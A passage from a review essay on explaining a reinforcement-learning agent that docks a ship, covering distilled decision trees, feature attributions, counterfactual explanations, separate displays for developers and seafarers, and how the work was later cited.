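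Some of Rudin's argument applies well to docking, because the network's inputs are meaningful quantities rather than raw pixels, where deep networks have the clearest advantage. But one of her objections is weaker here. The tree and the network both compute commands at every step, so a program can measure the gap between them each time and flag an explanation when the gap is large. This catches the clearest failures, but it doesn't show that the two models use the same inputs.

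Rudin's examples are also mostly single predictions, while a docking ship makes hundreds of decisions in a row, each affecting the next. Engelhardt and colleagues aimed to extend her argument to control. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight inputs has to touch down safely. An oblique tree of depth 2 solved the task with 31 adjustable numbers, compared with 9,797 in the network it learned from. Trees that split on one input at a time did not solve it even at depth 10. The lander chooses among only four actions, whereas the docking agent sets five continuous commands.

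In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) split the job of producing continuous commands between a neural network and a decision tree. They first train the network on recorded movements to carry out 8 or 16 skills, depending on the task. The tree, which has 64 leaves, then chooses a skill every ten steps, and the network turns it into movements of a robot arm. They compare this with a fully neural method and with ordinary decision trees that imitate the neural agent's commands directly. The table shows the average number of subtasks each method completed, using the best version of SkillTree and the plain version of the imitating trees.

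| Task | Neural method | Imitating tree (about 950–1,000 leaves) | SkillTree (64 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set | 3.08 | 2.11 | 3.25 |
| Kitchen, second set | 2.82 | 1.16 | 2.62 |
| CALVIN (drawer, lights and slider) | 2.80 | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

A small tree can therefore match a neural network at deciding what to do next, while a tree with about 15 times as many leaves copies the detailed movements poorly. This suggests using a tree in docking to choose between manoeuvres, such as backing out or swinging the stern towards the quay. But the part of SkillTree that moves the arm is still a black box, so a docking version would explain why the ship was backing out but not why a thruster was at 40 degrees.

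If the 312-leaf tree replaced the docking network, every thruster command would come from a known formula and fidelity would no longer be a problem. The attributions would still ignore the path through the tree and depend on where each input's zero lies. The tree is also far too large to read as a whole. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, so she would hardly count the tree as interpretable.

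### Asking the network what it would have done

In 2022, Gjærum and colleagues found a way to use the 312-leaf tree that depends less on its accuracy. They produce counterfactual explanations, which state how the action would have differed had the state been different: for example, if the ship had been moving faster towards the quay, the network would have reversed its thrusters. A good counterfactual changes the state as little as possible and the action as much as possible, and preferably changes only a few inputs. The method has three steps:

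1. Find the leaf for the ship's current state, and rank the other leaves by how many branch nodes lie between them and it.
2. Starting with the closest leaves, search each region for a state that strikes the best balance between a small change in the inputs and a large change in the action. This is quick because the action within a leaf is a linear function of the state.
3. Give that state to the network and record what it commands.

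A user can also ask why the network did one thing instead of another, in which case the search looks for a nearby state that leads to the requested action. (Anyone rebuilding the method should check the signs in the published formulas. As printed, they reward changing more inputs, and they push the action away from the requested one, which is the reverse of what the text describes.)

Over 250 states, the method took an average of 0.036 seconds per explanation for the docking agent, which is fast enough for live use. Ranking the leaves took most of that time.

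The network itself provides the action in each counterfactual explanation, so the explanation is true of the network even if the tree is inaccurate. The user never sees the tree's guess presented as the network's decision, which would be the most important fidelity problem for a single explanation. But the tree still determines which explanation the user sees. If a leaf fits the network badly, the search may choose a state in which the network acts almost as before, or miss a much closer state in which it acts differently. The ranking can also mislead, because two ships a centimetre apart in the harbour are far apart in the tree if they fall on either side of its first split. A true counterfactual also doesn't show that the attributions for the original action were right.

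The search can also produce physically impossible states. The authors illustrate this with a pendulum, where the inputs include the horizontal and vertical position of its free end. The end always lies on a circle, so changing only one coordinate nearly always describes a pendulum of the wrong length. The problem disappeared when they used the pendulum's angle instead.

Some of the docking agent's inputs depend on others. In a fixed harbour, the ship's position and heading relative to the berth determine the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. A counterfactual that moves the ship 20 metres closer to the quay but leaves the obstacle distance unchanged describes a situation that can't occur. The network's output would be real, but for a state unlike any in its training. Gjærum and colleagues raise the same objection to LIME and SHAP. They suggest adding known relationships between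 inputs as constraints on the search. The relationship is known here, because the simulator already calculates the obstacle inputs from the ship's position, but adding it could make the search harder.

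## Separate displays for developers and seafarers, and how the paper was received

The tree produces 40 attributions at every time step, and even if all of them were accurate, nobody could read them while a ship was approaching the quay. Gjærum and colleagues therefore proposed one display for the agent's developer and another for the seafarer or operator who supervises the ship.

### The argument for two displays

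Gjærum and colleagues begin with how the two users differ:

| | Developer | Seafarer or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | good analytical skills, perhaps little knowledge of ships | knows ships, perhaps without analytical skills |
| Setting | a simulator, where nothing can break | a real ship, with a risk of damage and injury |
| Time | studies runs afterwards, at leisure | watches live, under time pressure |
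| Other information | none competing for attention | other sensors and displays, and their own senses |
| Unusual situations | seeks them out to find faults | wants to avoid them |
| Response to bad behaviour | does not intervene | intervenes to prevent an accident |

Gjærum, Strümke, Alsos and Lekkas add that how well people understand a model depends partly on whether the explanation suits them. A seafarer with seconds to act has no time to study a detailed plot, while a developer looking for a fault needs more detail than a few summary figures provide, so the two need different displays.

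In *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels* (2019), which Gjærum and colleagues cite, Glomsrud and colleagues had already argued that the recipient's role should determine how detailed an explanation is, whether it has to arrive in real time, and what form it takes. They also thought people would need both explanations and thorough testing before they trusted an autonomous ship enough to deploy it.

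An explanation has to suit its recipient. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, by Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, reviews robots that explain themselves. It argues that when a robot explains its plan in terms of its own internal model, the explanation works only for people who know that model well. It may be useless to a non-expert.

The list of differences has weaker support. Gjærum and Alsos drew it up, and the paper reports no interviews with seafarers or observations of them at work. The paper also treats a seafarer on board and a remote operator as one user, although they differ on the points its argument depends on. An operator on shore is in no physical danger, can't feel the ship move or look over the side, and may have several ships to watch. By the paper's own reasoning, the operator may need a third display.

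The argument also leaves open what each display should contain, which depends on what the user has to decide. A developer wants to know why the network misbehaved, while a seafarer needs enough warning to take over if it is about to misbehave.

### What each user sees

The developer gets three sets of plots covering one docking run step by step: the attributions, the ship's state and the thruster commands. Shading on the command plots shows the difference between the network's commands and the tree's predictions. If the tunnel thruster's force jumps at step 300, for example, the developer can check which state variables were changing and which inputs had the largest attributions at that moment. Wide shading there means the tree was approximating the network poorly, so its attributions are unreliable at that step. Gjærum and colleagues say that these plots take too long to analyse for live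 use.

The seafarer's display shows a picture of the ship in the harbour. It draws the ship's state, the thruster commands, and the total force and turning moment on the ship itself. Four figures beside the picture give the importance of distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading.

Drawing the commands on the ship addresses a problem that Gjærum and colleagues had raised in their conference paper. A thruster's force and angle work together, so separate explanations of the two are incomplete. The total force may be the most useful thing on the display, because it shows which way the agent is pushing the ship. A program can calculate it from the network's commands alone, so unlike the four importance figures, it doesn't depend on the tree being accurate.

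### Merging 40 attributions into four

The merging takes two steps. First, each input's attributions for the five commands are added up, ignoring their signs:

I = |I₁| + |I₂| + |I₃| + |I₄| + |I₅|

Then the inputs are added together in groups. The absolute attributions for any one command sum to 1, because each is a share of the total contribution to that command. Five commands therefore give a total of 5, and dividing by 5 turns the sums into percentages. (If the tree predicts a constant for one of the commands, that command has no attributions and the total is 4.) The numbers below are invented:

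| Group | Inputs | Sum | Share | Average per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to berth | x̃, ỹ | 2.0 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Velocity | u, v, r | 1.2 | 24% | 0.40 |
| Obstacle | d_obs, ψ̃_obs | 1.1 | 22% | 0.55 |
| Heading | ψ̃ | 0.7 | 14% | 0.70 |

Ignoring the signs is reasonable up to a point. If sideways speed had an attribution of +0.4 for one thruster and −0.4 for another, their signed sum would be zero, even though the input mattered to both. But without the signs, the seafarer can't see the direction of any influence. Obstacles get 22% whether the nearby quay makes the agent push away from it or towards it, and a seafarer would probably ask about that direction first.

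Opposite influences within a group also add up when they should cancel. If an obstacle's distance adds 10 kilonewtons to a thruster's force and its direction subtracts 10, the force does not change, yet both raise the figure for obstacles.

The groups also contain different numbers of inputs. If all eight inputs mattered equally, velocity would get 37.5% and heading 12.5%, because velocity combines three inputs and heading has only one. In the example, heading ranks last as a group but second by average per input, while velocity drops from second to last. Adding the shares is still a fair way to show how much velocity counted altogether, but a seafarer looking at four figures will naturally assume that the groups started out equal.

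All five commands also count equally, regardless of their effect on the ship. The angle of an idle azimuth thruster has no effect but still supplies a fifth of the total. When both azimuth thrusters are idle, their angles account for two fifths of the explanation the seafarer sees.

Gjærum and colleagues warn against confusing an input's importance with its value. High importance for velocity means that velocity played a large part in the commands, not that the ship is moving fast. The two are easy to confuse under pressure, and the attribution formula makes this easier because it multiplies each coefficient by the input's current value. Velocity gets no importance when the ship is at rest, and its importance tends to rise as the ship speeds up. A seafarer could therefore watch the display for a long time before seeing a case where speed and importance clearly differ.

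### A warning only the developer gets

The seafarer's display, as Gjærum and colleagues describe it, has no equivalent of the shading that shows the developer where the tree and network disagree. The seafarer seems to need such a warning more, because a seafarer who believes a bad explanation may fail to take over, while a developer would only lose some time. The alarm that Gjærum and colleagues had suggested in the conference paper, triggered by a large difference between tree and network, would suit the seafarer's display, and a warning light would take up little room.

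Such an alarm would need testing first. A wide gap can also mean that the tree fits one region badly while the network is steering well, and a seafarer who hears many false alarms will start to ignore them. The researchers don't report how often the gap widened before a collision, or how early.

### Would the displays help anyone?

Gjærum and colleagues did not test either display on users. They acknowledge this and call for tests with both developers and seafarers to examine how efficiently the displays convey information and how they affect trust. Two years later, in the abstract of the doctoral thesis, Gjærum still presents the two displays as suggestions.

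The paper ends with the hope that the displays are a step towards "understanding, or at least trusting, the model". This makes trust a modest fallback for when understanding is out of reach. But trust is only useful when the system is trustworthy, and this agent sometimes hits the harbour. A seafarer who trusts it without understanding it is likely to intervene too late. Gjærum warns about too much trust in the thesis, and that warning fits the docking agent better than the paper's closing line.

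The best evidence on explanations and trust comes from cars. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 studies of automated road vehicles to see what ship designers could learn from them. Participants typically experienced automated driving with and without explanations, then filled in questionnaires. Fourteen studies used driving simulators, and the median sample was 40 people. Explanations generally increased trust and in most cases reduced anxiety, though neither effect was always statistically significant. Their effect on understanding was significant in every study that measured it.

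If ships are like cars in this respect, understanding is a more dependable benefit than trust, the reverse of what the paper's phrase suggests. The comparison is loose, because people in an automated car are not usually professionals whose job is to supervise it. Questionnaires also measure how much people trust a system, not whether they trust it at the right moments. A better test for docking would show seafarers recorded runs, some ending in a collision, and measure whether the display helped them take over in the bad runs and let the good ones continue.

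*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) came closer to this kind of test, using agents that play the video game Pacman. Participants picked the better of two agents and described an agent's strategy. Some saw clips of situations likely to come up in play, and others saw clips that an algorithm had selected as important based on the agent's estimates of each action's reward. Some of the clips also had saliency maps, the image equivalent of feature attributions, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen the agent relied on.

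People who saw the important situations did significantly better. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that they helped people see what information an agent was using. Four labelled figures are easier to read than a heat map, so the seafarer's display might work better. For the developer, the result suggests that choosing the right moments to plot may matter more than plotting the attributions, since the ship may sit at its berth for most of a run.

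The seafarer's display also shows only the present moment. Marfil and colleagues cite an experiment by Das and colleagues in which non-experts had to work out why a robot had failed and what to do about it. The most effective explanations included the context of the failure and the robot's past actions. Showing the ship's recent path and commands might therefore help a seafarer more than another importance figure.

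Research with maritime users gives some reason for optimism. Ranjan and colleagues cite a 2024 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, which found that showing operators in safety-critical fields the inner workings of automation improved their situational awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload. They also cite a 2024 study by Houweling and colleagues, in which augmented reality improved navigators' understanding of their surroundings and their performance. Neither finding is specifically about attributions.

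Schmitz (2025) used qualitative research and conceptual analysis to study trust and control in an autonomous maritime system for places such as the waters under Arctic ice. Operators' trust depended on both the system's technical performance and the credibility of the people behind it. If the same is true of docking, a display can build only part of the trust that Gjærum and colleagues hope for.

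### Other ways to fit explanations to users

Alsos took the question further in another article in the same special issue, *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Veitch and Alsos, 2021). Veitch and Alsos note that research on explaining autonomous vessels had mostly served developers, and that explanations that work for experts don't necessarily work for end users. According to Ranjan and colleagues, the article distinguishes the needs of three groups (developers, primary users and secondary users), while the docking paper allows for two.

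Designers can also involve users from the start instead of asking them to judge a finished display. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* describes a project that took this approach with the watchstanders who staff the command centre. If seafarers had been involved early in designing the docking displays, they might have said that they wanted to know the direction of an influence, or that they had no use for importance figures.

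Attributions can also be put into words. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, argue that non-experts find importance scores hard to interpret without further explanation. They gave language models an agent's state, action and attributions from Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and asked them to explain the action. Models that were only prompted to reason step by step often made logical errors. Repeated criticism and revision raised the larger models' scores for sound reasoning by 23% on average, and extra training raised the smaller models' scores by 58%.

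These scores measure whether the text is logical and agrees with the attributions, not whether a non-expert understands it. Readers would find it harder to doubt a fluent sentence about a wrong attribution than a wrong number. Reading also takes time, so text would probably suit a review after docking better than live supervision.

### Who took up the work

The main follow-up was the group's own work on counterfactual explanations, in which Gjærum and colleagues cite the docking paper.

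Researchers outside the group have mostly cited the work in passing. Ranjan and colleagues cite two of the group's 2021 publications as examples of explanation methods proposed to make autonomous vessels more trustworthy. They found a notable lack of evidence on how such explanations affect trust in real life, so they turned to cars.

The review by Marfil and colleagues, which counts publications in the field up to January 2024, cites the docking paper only for its type of tree, in particular for limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth. It discusses the later counterfactual method at much greater length. Marfil and colleagues sort ways of explaining robots using the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on cause and effect. From lowest to highest, its rungs are noticing patterns, predicting the effects of an action, and imagining what would have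 happened if things had been different. They put only three of nine approaches on the top rung, including the group's counterfactual method.

They add that the method suits low-level controllers, because it relates single states to single actions. A seafarer can use it to find out what the network would have commanded if the ship had been moving faster, but not whether the ship would still have docked, or why the agent approached the berth stern first.

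In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) mistakenly cite the docking paper as an example of using LIME to explain a ship's policy. The paper used linear model trees. They may have been thinking of the docking team's 2021 comparison of LIME, SHAP and trees, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among its references.

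The mistake is unfortunate because their own method is closely related to the docking trees. It also divides the possible states into regions with a linear function in each, but it assigns each state to the nearest of a set of reference points instead of applying a series of tests. It adds regions where a second network estimates that the linear function's actions would earn the least reward. A method guided by reward could distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones, whereas the docking trees weigh errors in a command only by size. They count an error in the angle of an idle thruster as much as an equally large error that sends the ship into the quay.

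The project most similar to the docking paper was *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel using SHAP and LIME* (2023), a master's thesis from the same university, NTNU. It used PPO to train an agent with nine inputs and five commands for two azimuth thrusters and a tunnel thruster. It then explained the result with SHAP and LIME, which Gjærum and colleagues had considered too slow or unreliable for live use. Part of the aim was to help a captain decide when to overrule the system. The thesis reports attributions for every command but leaves open how anyone would use them in practice. It recommends exploring counterfactual explanations and adding wind, currents and moving obstacles to the simulation.

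The paper therefore appears to have drawn little response. None of these outside works builds trees with ordered feature splitting, and none uses or tests either display.
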